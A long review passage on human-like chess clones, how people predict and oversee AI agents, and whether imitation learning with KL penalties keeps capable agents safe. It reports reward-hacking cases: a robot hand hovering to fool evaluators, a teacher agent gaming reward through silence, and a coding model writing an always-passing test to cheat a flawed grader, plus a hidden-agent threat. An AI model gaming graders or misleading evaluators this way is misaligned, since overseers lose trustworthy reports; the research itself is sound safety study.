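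If the same theory holds for games, it explains why a strong engine is hard to predict. "Play the best move" is a single, familiar concept, but a club player cannot apply it as the engine does. A clone of club players comes closer to meeting the last condition. However, a clone that samples its moves also resembles the noisy ranking, since even someone who understands the clone perfectly cannot know which move it will draw. The clone's advantage should also depend on the overseer. A grandmaster may find it easier to predict an engine's best move than to guess which of several blunders a clone of beginners will choose.

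Popowski and colleagues asked participants only to predict the rankings, not to say whether a ranking was wrong. They note that earlier work had found detecting errors to be a different task.

People can also learn to understand some play that is not human-like. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to people through example positions. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the positions along with parts of the program's search, and all four improved afterward. The study was small and its participants were exceptional players, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary overseer could learn this way.

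### Chess engines adapted to weaker partners

An agent can be easier for people to work with without imitating them. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) adapted strong chess engines to weaker partners. They started from players' common complaint that they copy an engine's recommended move and then cannot find the right way to continue. They call a strong agent's action interpretable if a weaker agent can follow it up effectively. This definition tests whether someone can take over from the agent, which matters for correcting it, but not whether anyone can predict its moves or recognise its errors.

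The study used two team versions of chess in which each team pairs a strong player with a weak one. In the first, a coin flip before every move decides which partner makes it, and the partners cannot consult each other. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong player (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player (the hand) chooses a move with it. Hikaru Nakamura, a grandmaster, has said that when he plays as the brain with a weaker partner, he often chooses moves that are not the best but suit that partner.

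The weak player was Maia 1100, the network trained on games by players rated 1100–1199. The strong player on one side was Leela, the self-play engine, and on the other it was one of three adapted agents:

- The tree agent added a search to Maia's own move probabilities and evaluations, so its plans assumed that everyone would play like Maia.
- The expector used models of the other players to calculate which choice would give its team the best average chance of winning. In the coin-flip game, it looked two half-moves ahead and allowed for every combination of strong and weak players making those moves.
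- The attuned agent was a copy of Leela that continued training in the team games.

All three beat Leela's team in both versions, scoring above the 50% that would mean equal strength. The expector did best in the coin-flip game, with 66.5%, and the tree agent in hand and brain, with about 60%. But in ordinary chess against Leela, the expector scored only 14% and the tree agent 0.5%. A team with Maia in both roles scored just 40% against Leela's team in hand and brain, so being weaker than Leela was not itself an advantage in the team games.

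In the coin-flip games, the expector's own moves reduced its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner's moves lost an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 when the same network played as Leela's partner. The partner's improvement was four times as large as the expector's extra loss.

Hamade and colleagues found that some of this came from the adapted agents setting traps for the weak player on the other team, rather than making the game easier for a partner. In hand and brain, the tree agent's choices made its own partner's moves slightly worse, and its advantage came from causing mistakes by the opponents. A high team score therefore does not show that a weaker partner can follow the agent's play, even by the researchers' own definition.

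The partners in these experiments were all programs, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people for later work. They paired the expector with networks trained to imitate 23 individual players, while the expector planned as though each partner were an ordinary Maia network. Its median score fell to 53.3%, but it was still clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. When they replaced Maia 1100 with a weakened version of Stockfish of similar strength, agents designed for Maia lost. Adapting an engine to a weak partner therefore requires accounting for how that partner plays, as well as how strong it is.

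### Judging an agent by human patterns of ability

People rarely test an agent on everything they want it to do. They see it succeed or fail at a few things and infer the rest, usually from what they know of other people. A person who can solve a difficult chess problem can almost certainly see a simple threat to their queen. An agent that solves the same problem may miss the threat, and the more human the agent seems, the less likely an overseer may be to question the inference.

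Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, illustrate the danger with two invented models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits relies on it only for arithmetic, and it is always right. The same user might reasonably trust the second with all mathematics. If the questions are split evenly among the three subjects, the second model is wrong a third of the time, although it can do everything the first can and more.

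To study how people make these inferences, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples based on questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to prompt a revision. A network trained on the responses predicted fairly well when people would revise their estimates. It predicted more revisions after a wrong answer than after a right one.

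Vafa and colleagues then used this network to estimate what people would expect of eight language models, and compared the expectations with the models' actual answers. For users who would rely on a model if they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who required 99% confidence, it came last, but the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. At the 99% setting, the score also depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions each model got wrong, and very little on how many it got wrong. Much better models have since replaced all eight, but the experiment was mainly about how people generalise, which is less likely to have changed.

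Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of people who solve a certain hard chess problem also solve a certain easy one, but that an agent solves the easy one in only 70% of the runs in which it solves the hard one. An overseer who looks at 100 such runs and assumes the human rate applies would expect about five failures on the easy problem, when there would be about 30.

In this example, a direct test would usually reveal the difference. An agent that fails the easy problem 30% of the time has about an 85% chance of failing at least twice in ten attempts, compared with 9% for an agent that fails 5% of the time. But people may not run the test, because the problem looks too easy to need one, and they may not draw the right conclusion from it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence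 that they were not.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) measured the same habit with 414 school mathematics problems, defining a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict that of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find harder. This relationship was about half as strong in the predictions for ChatGPT as in those for a person, but for ChatGPT it should have been absent. Participants also lowered their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than a hard one, although the two failures were equally informative about its general ability.

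### Whether a human appearance makes the problem worse

Dreyfuss and Raux also changed how human an AI seemed while keeping its performance the same. Participants repeatedly assigned mathematics problems to a person or to the AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. They could see whether each problem came from an easy or a hard set. People answered 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each set correctly. After 60 choices, participants decided who should do ten more problems from each set.

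The best plan was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would average 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using the AI for everything. For 59 participants, the AI had a name, produced its answers as though typing them, and appeared in the instructions as an active agent. The other 58 saw a "black box" described in neutral terms. With the human-like presentation, 34% used the AI for everything and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% with the black box.

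This is fairly direct evidence that a human appearance can lead people to misjudge where a program will fail, though the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people. The experiment varied only the program's presentation, whereas a clone resembles people in its behavior. If a clone also succeeded and failed where people do, the participants' assumptions would have been correct for it.

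In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux varied the errors themselves. They showed parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had misunderstood the question and given a useless answer. One group of 451 people saw mistakes that a person might plausibly make, while another group of 454 saw stranger ones. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, a plausible mistake might be to explain where to install one, while a stranger mistake might be to recommend baby food.

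Trust fell by 75% more after the strange mistakes. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and links to articles, 39% of participants who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Dewey's answers were mostly good, so the strange mistakes made people too suspicious. The same tendency might be useful with a less reliable system. A strange error would alert people that something was wrong, but an equally harmful human-like error would not, so overseers of a human-like agent get fewer warnings.

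People also assume that AI systems will make the same choices as people. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. Overseers can also base their expectations on other software. In a study described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), people with 50–100 hours of experience in StarCraft II expected an experimental agent to behave like the computer opponents in commercial games. Many held on to wrong ideas about it despite warnings, and some were ready to give up on it after a few failures. Contrasting examples of its good and bad behaviour, with consistent explanations, helped to correct their expectations.

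The risk with game agents is that they resemble people only partly. A clone's human-like moves are good evidence of human-like habits, but much weaker evidence of the abilities that normally accompany them. The strongest of the original Maia networks, for instance, played clearly below the level of the players it copied. An overseer who watches such a clone play a sensible opening may assume that it will also see a three-move combination, because a person who plays that opening well usually would.

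### Correcting feedback from a mistaken overseer

Designers may still be able to learn from an overseer's feedback if they know what the overseer wrongly believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when this is possible. Its example is an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave a good rating when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from that angle the hand appeared to be holding it. Training then rewarded the hand for hovering there.

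Lang and Forré describe an agent's behaviour as a list of features that the evaluator cares about, each present to some degree. If a(f) is the degree to which feature f is actually present and R(f) is how much the evaluator values it, the true value of the behaviour is

Σ a(f) × R(f).

But the evaluator can only rate what they believe happened. If b(f) is the degree to which they believe the feature is present, their rating is

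Σ b(f) × R(f).

If the evaluator gives 10 points to a video in which the hand hovers, ordinary training assigns those points to hovering. A designer who knows that the evaluator mistook the hovering for a grasp can instead conclude that R(grasp) = 10 and reward the hand for grasping from then on.

That rating leaves the value of hovering unknown, because the evaluator has never knowingly rated it. If a second camera shows the gap between hand and ball and the evaluator then gives 0 points, the designer also learns that R(hover) = 0. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the designer can recover the value of every possible behaviour if each combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has at some point believed to be present.

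Designers rarely know exactly what an evaluator believes or which features the evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré show that a broader model will also work if it can represent all the values and ratings that an exact model allows, and if the evaluator's beliefs cover its features in the same way. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but the paper is theoretical and they do not test this with evaluators.

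Human-likeness might make the correction easier, since overseers who treat an agent as a person will tend to be wrong in consistent ways. Dreyfuss and Raux measured people's habit of assuming that an AI finds the same problems hard as people do, and this habit is regular enough for a designer to include in a model of the overseer's beliefs. But the correction applies only to training, so an overseer who wrongly believes that the hand is holding the ball will still not stop it in time.

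### Why watching an agent in one setting may not be enough

An overseer can try to predict an agent by watching it, without making assumptions about how human-like it is. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much an observer can predict this way. It considers an agent that knows the effect of every available action in the setting where people observe it, and always takes the action it expects to work best. An observer with unlimited data from that setting tries to predict what the agent will do in a different one.

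Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure also affects how well patients do, and 40% of them have healthy blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment A works for half and treatment B for all. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Nobody has observed how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure had changed, and the AI might expect various things. Bellot and colleagues give two sets of expectations that fit everything the observer has seen:

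| Situation | Treatment A works | Treatment B works | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, as observed | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first set of expectations | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second set of expectations | 80% | 40% | A |

More data of the same kind would not reveal which set the AI has. The observer can rule out an action only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of an alternative. With the second drug, treatment B is certain to work only for the 40% of patients whose results are known, so its worst case is 40%. Treatment A works for half of those patients and might work for everyone else, so its best case is 20% + 60% = 80%, and the observer cannot rule it out. B's best case is 100% and A's worst case is 20%, so the observer cannot rule out B either.

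The outcome changes if the new setting is more like the old one. Suppose 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure and responded to the treatments in the same proportions. Treatment B's worst case would then be 90% and treatment A's best case 55% (45% + 10%), so the observer could be sure the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new setting if an observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if only one action remains.

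An overseer who assumes that an agent will act as a person would can predict its behavior in situations where observation alone permits no prediction. But humanlike behavior in familiar settings does not prove that the assumption holds in unfamiliar ones. A clone that has always matched club players in ordinary positions may play quite differently from them in a position that no club player has reached. Bellot and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly to such a clone, because the clone samples from human move probabilities instead of choosing the action with the best expected outcome. Even so, the difference between familiar and new settings limits what an overseer can learn from the clone's past games.

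### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked people to predict the moves of both a human-like game agent and a stronger, less human-like one, though several come close. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had 25 people watch 20 steps of a human player's movements on a simple grid and predict the next five. In a separate study, people did the same for scripted programs. But the human players were acting out the same ten scripts as the programs, with instructions such as patrolling clockwise, so neither kind of player was trying to win or had learned from human games.

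Other researchers have varied how a game agent explains itself and asked people to predict its actions. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people watched agents play StarCraft II, with one of two kinds of explanation or none, and then predicted the agents' next actions. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) compared two versions of an explanation in 17 prediction tasks across three games. Neither study varied how human-like the agent was.

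A decisive experiment would have to separate human-likeness from strength, since a comparison between Maia and full-strength Stockfish would change both. Chess already has suitable programs for four conditions:

| Playing strength | Human-like agent | Less human-like agent |
|---|---|---|
| About 1500 | A clone of players rated 1500 | Stockfish limited to the same strength |
| About 2500 | Allie with search scaled to thinking time | Stockfish limited to the same strength |

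Players at several rating levels would each watch games by one agent, practise predicting it with feedback, and then take three tests. The researchers would tell these players only that they were watching a chess program, because the agent's description affected the results in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. They could tell another group that the agent was trained on human games.

In the first test, participants would divide 100% among the agent's possible next moves, and the researchers would calculate the log loss. An agent that varies its moves produces some loss even for someone who knows its probabilities exactly, so the researchers would need to report the loss both with and without this unavoidable part. The first figure shows how often the agent would surprise an overseer, and the second shows how well the overseer understands it.

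The second test would measure how well people predict the agent's failures. Before each move, participants would estimate the chance that the agent would blunder. The researchers could run the agent many times from each position to find the true rate. They should include positions that are easy for people but hard for the agent, because judging the agent by human standards would mislead participants most there.

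For the third test, the researchers would secretly replace the agent in some games with a faulty copy, for instance one that ignores attacks along long diagonals. Participants could stop a game whenever they thought something was wrong. The researchers would count how many faulty games and how many sound games each participant stopped, since a person who stopped every game would catch every fault. The faults would have to reduce each agent's performance by about the same amount, or the weaker agents' faults might be harder to see because they mattered less.

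If people did better on all three tests with the human-like agents at both playing strengths, that would be strong evidence that human-likeness helps oversight, at least in chess. If they predicted the next move better but missed more blunders and stopped fewer faulty games, human-likeness would be making overseers more confident without making them better at catching mistakes.

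## Whether staying close to human behaviour keeps a capable agent safe

If overseers cannot reliably foresee or catch an agent's mistakes, they depend more on its design. One proposal is to build agents that do only what people would do. Designers can train a pure imitator, or train an agent to seek reward and penalise it for departing from an imitator. The evidence on both approaches is mainly arguments and theorems, with a few small experiments.

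### The argument for pure imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a very advanced program trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept extinction. A program that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. They contrast imitators with reinforcement-learning agents that plan over long periods and are trained to be as competent as possible, and they recommend that regulators treat the two differently.

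The first part of this argument is weaker than the second. People may have failed to take over the world because they lacked the means, so we can't infer from history what someone with far more power would do. The claim that few people would accept extinction does not depend on that history. The conclusion is also narrow, because an agent that imitates people would lie and cheat about as often as they do, and thousands of copies could do great harm without causing extinction.

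### Whether an imitator could become a better planner than people

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that imitation could produce a dangerous planner. People plan, so a program that imitates their decisions well should learn something like their planning process, but it is unlikely to learn exactly the right one. In Krueger's example, a person plans a limited number of steps ahead, and a program learns to plan in the same way but without the limit.

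Suppose chess players look three moves ahead. In positions where looking further would not change their choice, an unlimited search predicts their moves as well as a three-move search. It may also be simpler to describe, because it needs no stopping rule. An imitator that learned the unlimited search would play like a person in those positions and far better in others. In chess, this would only make it too strong, but Krueger worries that in the wider world such a planner would pursue goals of its own that people do not share.

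Cohen and Hutter reply that such a program would fit the data badly, because human records are full of imperfect planning. In the invented pawn position, half the players advance the pawn, so a model that gave all its probability to the correct capture would have infinite log loss. A model that planned like a person in most situations and optimally in a few would be more complicated than one that always planned like a person. They add that the argument confuses two kinds of competence, since careful human effort, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, is nothing like seizing all available resources to make sure of success.

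Cohen and Hutter must assume that the data contain enough evidence of people's limits, and that the program will respect those limits in situations outside the data. Krueger must assume that the program learns a planner without those limits despite that evidence, perhaps temporarily during training, and that the result is dangerous. Krueger is uncertain about this, and notes that errors in imitation might be harmless and that designers could choose models that cannot easily learn to plan.

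Game agents provide some evidence for Cohen and Hutter's side. Clones of strong chess players tend to play worse than those players, probably in part because the clones calculate too little. But these clones are small networks that choose moves without search, so they provide little evidence about far more capable imitators.

A related worry is that a program must be able to plan to predict people who plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A program predicting how someone would arrange to manufacture computers might work out a series of emails, but those emails would be only a step in the prediction unless something sent them. They are less certain about the possibility that a hidden agent inside the program imitates people during training and acts differently later. Part of their reply depends on the design of the network, and they acknowledge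 that it is not conclusive.

### Why closeness to a clone is not closeness to people

Designers who want an agent to outperform people often start with an imitator and train it further with reinforcement learning. In Diplomacy, a KL penalty for departing from the imitator kept such agents fairly human-like, and developers use the same penalty for language models. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that all the leading language models were trained with this penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some newer work leaves it out.

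The penalty measures the agent's distance from a clone, but designers care about its distance from people. Suppose people never take a certain action, while a slightly uncertain clone gives it a probability of 0.001. An agent that copies the clone exactly pays no penalty. The clone also predicts people very well, with a log loss of only −log(0.999), or about 0.001. Yet the KL divergence from the agent's policy to people's is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something that people never do.

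An action taken once in a thousand decisions may not matter much. But Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can turn a clone's slight uncertainty into a lasting change of behaviour. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how people act. It works as follows:

1. The imitator gives more weight to shorter programs and to programs that have predicted people's past actions well.
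2. Take any of these programs and an event that has never happened. A second program makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts that people will do whatever earns the agent a near-maximal reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. The extra length describes the event, the reward, the level of reward to aim for and a search for suitable actions. Its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
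4. Until the event happens, the two programs predict equally well, so further data do not change the ratio of their weights.
5. When the event happens, the imitator still gives at least about 2^(−Δ) of its weight to reward-seeking behaviour. An agent that behaves this way from then on pays a total penalty of at most about −log(2^(−Δ)), or 0.69Δ.

The total stays small because each odd action makes the next one more probable under the clone. In an invented example, a clone gives 0.1% of its weight to the hypothesis that people always take action X after a certain event, and 99.9% to the hypothesis that they take it 1% of the time. Each time the event happens, the agent takes X.

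| Decision after the event | Clone's probability of X | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.011 | 4.51 |
| Second | 0.100 | 2.30 |
| Third | 0.910 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Total for 100 decisions | | 6.91 |

If the clone ignored the agent's earlier actions, each X would add 4.51 to the agent's measured departure from the clone, and a hundred would add 451. Because the clone takes those actions into account, the agent is in effect penalised only once, for switching to X. If the designers set λ, the penalty per unit of departure, to 0.1, the switch carries a penalty equivalent to 0.69 points of reward. An agent that gains 0.01 points per decision from X would make up for this after 70 decisions, so switching becomes more attractive as the task gets longer.

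Collecting more data does little to prevent this. The limit on the penalty depends on how briefly one can describe the new event, and simple events keep happening for the first time. For example, a clone's data may contain no chess game in which both sides have three knights, though this takes only a few words to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

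No computer can run the ideal imitator in the theorem. The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy with a small penalty exists, but not that training would find it. Near-maximal reward is harmful only if the reward differs from what the designers want. In Diplomacy and Hanabi, the designers want a high score, so the success of KL penalties in those games does not test the theorem's warning.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

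Cohen and colleagues tested part of their reasoning with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The agent earned more reward when an automatic rating of the student's reply was more positive. Mixtral was also the anchor, and the agent's total KL divergence from it over the conversation could not exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

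An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The first few silences used much of the agent's budget, but continuing the pattern used very little. With a budget of 10, the agent did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared these conversations with ones in which Mixtral played the teacher without further training. It judged the conversations without further training better 85% of the time against the budget-10 agent and 89% of the time against the budget-20 agent.

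A budget of 10 allows behaviour as rare as one in 22,000 under the anchor model, Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent had moved further from people than from Mixtral, though they could not measure this directly.

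When the researchers lengthened the conversation but kept the budget the same, silence became more common at a budget of 20 and stayed about as common at 10. A low average penalty per word can therefore hide a large change in behaviour. However, the experiment does not show that the best way to earn reward is usually simple, because saying nothing would be simple whatever the reward was.

A tighter limit can prevent a particular kind of misbehaviour, but it also restricts useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems with a flawed grader. The model could get full marks for a wrong solution by supplying its own test that always passed. Without a KL penalty, it learned to do this in 42–55% of its answers, depending on the instructions it received. An ordinary KL penalty eliminated the cheating, but also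 much of the improvement in problem-solving. Under the instructions used in training, the model solved 38.0% of problems before training, 45.4% after training without the penalty and 40.7% after training with it.

Zhao and colleagues kept more of the gain by penalising changes only in how the model answered without special instructions. The model then solved 44.2% of problems and cheated in 0.2% of its answers. In both cases the anchor was the original chat model, which never cheated in this way, rather than a clone of people. The experiment shows that a penalty can block a known exploit, but it does not test the new situations the theorem covers.

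### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose a different anchor, based on an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator considers only its most credible hypotheses about people, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities often sum to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person to choose. For example, it might have two credible hypotheses about the pawn position:

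| | Advance | Capture | Third move | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Second hypothesis | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Imitator | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If one credible hypothesis predicted that people always take action X after a new event and another predicted that they never do, the imitator would give X a probability of zero.

If one of the credible hypotheses describes people's behaviour correctly, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so the penalty for departing from the imitator is at least as large as the penalty for departing from people. An agent that stays within its budget is therefore at least as close to people as the designers intended, and it never does anything that people never do. To stay within budget, the agent must also sometimes ask for help instead of acting. Cohen and colleagues describe the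 new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda measured how often the imitator asks an expert for help in a simulated travel agency, where it learned to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients. It started with about half a million hypotheses about how the expert chose restaurants. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation in three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of requests.

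They also prove that the imitator's requests become rarer over time, but the guarantee is weak. It limits the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of a request. With the settings used for the travel agency, that limit is more than 10^42, so even a request at every one of the 32,768 steps would satisfy it. Requests would also be most frequent in unfamiliar situations, where people may have little time to answer or may not know what to do.

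The guarantee holds only if the imitator's hypotheses include the true description of people's behaviour from the start, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is often unrealistic. No one knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that training several models and comparing their predictions may be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

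### Clones that are wrongly confident

The theorem concerns an imitator that remains open to many possibilities in new situations. Neural networks can make the opposite error of being too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots with continuous actions, such as the position of a joint. The clones predict a mean action and a standard deviation, which should be large where the clone cannot reliably predict what a person would do. Instead, the standard deviation fell almost to zero in situations far from the human demonstrations.

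This makes the penalty enormous. If the agent's actions have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the clone's have μ₀ and σ₀, the KL divergence for one action is

log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

Suppose the agent's mean action differs from the clone's by 0.2 and the agent's standard deviation is 0.1. The divergence is 2 if the clone's standard deviation is also 0.1, but about 247 if the clone's is 0.01. In the second case, the penalty forces the agent towards the clone's mean action, even where that action is a bad guess about what a person would do.

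Rudner and colleagues argue that setting a minimum standard deviation does not solve the problem, because the clone's uncertainty should grow as the agent moves away from the data. They replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty does grow this way, and the agents learned much better. Their goal was faster learning, but the result also matters for safety. In unfamiliar situations, a KL penalty may be too small for strange actions or too large for sensible ones, depending on how uncertain the clone is.

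### Learning after the imitation ends

Another objection is that pure imitators may be safe only because they lack an important human ability, continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes this as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems do not have it built in. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation will not provide it in practice.

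Byrnes imagines a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trained to predict another program's actions as that program learns the video game Breakout over a million steps. The transformer's weights then stay fixed. It might copy the program's play at a level it has seen. But to copy the learning itself, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to the other program's weights without changing its own. Byrnes expects the same problem with people. A language model might imitate someone today, or the same person after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but not the years of learning through which that person could create a new field.

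*Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* suggests that a faithful simulation of a person could run faster as technology improves and so become, in effect, a superhuman AI safety researcher. If Byrnes is right, the extra speed would not help with problems that take a person months of learning to solve.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, the kind in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, could reproduce human learning. Some commenters on the post think that real language models could also learn continually by writing notes to themselves and reading them later, and that reinforcement learning on long tasks could improve this skill. Byrnes replies that notes are of little use to a model whose weights lack the concepts needed to understand them. As a test, Byrnes proposes training a model on data with all linear algebra removed and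 then giving it a textbook on the subject. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on what it read, but nobody has run the experiment. The achievements of today's leading language models do not settle the question either, because their training includes reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

Designers could add a separate method that keeps updating the agent's weights as it works. But if that method favours whatever succeeds, the agent is no longer a pure imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer applies to it. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained their Diplomacy clone further without a KL penalty, it drifted away from human play. A penalty could slow this drift, but as the agent learned things that people do not know, it would more often reach situations for which the clone had no human examples.

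## Copying one player, and telling machine play from human play

Most of the agents described so far imitate a group, such as all Lichess players with a certain rating. Players with the same rating can still differ in their openings, the risks they take and the mistakes they repeat. A model of one player could show that player what to practise, but it could also help an opponent or an impostor. A program can use the same habits to identify who played a game, and it can also look for signs that the player was a machine.

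### From a rating group to one person

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned 400 copies of the original Maia network for players rated 1900, training each one further on the games of a single Lichess player. Starting from a Maia network closer to the player's own rating made little difference. On average, these personal models matched 4–5 percentage points more of their players' moves than the nearest standard Maia network did. The gain depended on how many of the player's games were used for training.

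| Games by the player | Nearest Maia network | Personal model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Fine-tuning was worthwhile from about 5,000 games, but gaining four points or more required at least 20,000 games. With only 1,000 games, the network probably memorised details that did not recur in the player's other games.

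The personal models predicted both good moves and blunders better than the standard model did. A coach could look for mistakes that the personal model considered likely and the standard one did not. These should be relatively easy to correct, since other players usually avoid them. Early attempts to model grandmasters this way produced smaller gains.

Few people have played enough for this method. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, estimate that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played so many. Their own method, Maia4All, needs about 20 games. It extends Maia-2's embeddings from rating bands to individual players:

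1. The researchers give a separate embedding to each of many very active players, called prototypes, drawn equally from all the rating bands. They then train the whole network on the prototypes' games.
2. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose moves are most similar. A weighted average of their embeddings becomes the new player's starting embedding.
3. Training adjusts only that embedding to fit the new player's games and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

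Maia4All matched 53.2% of a new player's moves with 20 games and 53.7% with 500, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Fitting an embedding to 20 games without the prototypes gave only 51.9%. Maia4All's gain from 20 games is about as large as the earlier method's gain from 5,000 games, but much smaller than that method's gain for the most active players.

Matilda, the program that combines Maia-3 with an engine's evaluations, stores each player's style in 32 numbers. Carlson compared predictions made using a player's own numbers with those made using a generic set. For players rated above 2500, the personal numbers lowered log loss by only 0.4% and barely changed accuracy. The gain was larger among club players, reaching 1.4% for those rated 1000–1250. It was greatest in the opening and disappeared when players had less than ten seconds left. Carlson concludes that style is mostly a preference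 among reasonable moves.

Some of what looks like personal style may be common to players with similar ratings. Carlson also gave new club players the average style numbers of others in the same 250-point rating band, which lowered log loss by 0.81% before the model had seen any of their games. Starting from the generic set and fitting the numbers to 500 of a player's own moves lowered it only slightly more, by 0.94%. Maia4All's prototypes also carry information about playing strength, so some of its improvement over Maia-2 may come from that rather than from personal style.

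### Whether accuracy misses style

A player who likes two moves equally can play only one of them, so move-matching accuracy may understate how well a model captures someone's style. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) examined this with 16 famous players, including Fischer, Kasparov and Tal. Giving each player an embedding in Maia-2 raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 45.5%. Adding a search of 100 simulated lines cut accuracy to 26.3%.

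For a different measure, the researchers sorted moves into 225 categories according to the board before and after each move, and compared how often the player's moves and the model's fell into each category. A score of 0 means identical proportions and 1 means no overlap. The average was 0.159 for Maia-2, 0.141 with personal embeddings and 0.101 with search as well. By this measure, search made the models more like the players they copied.

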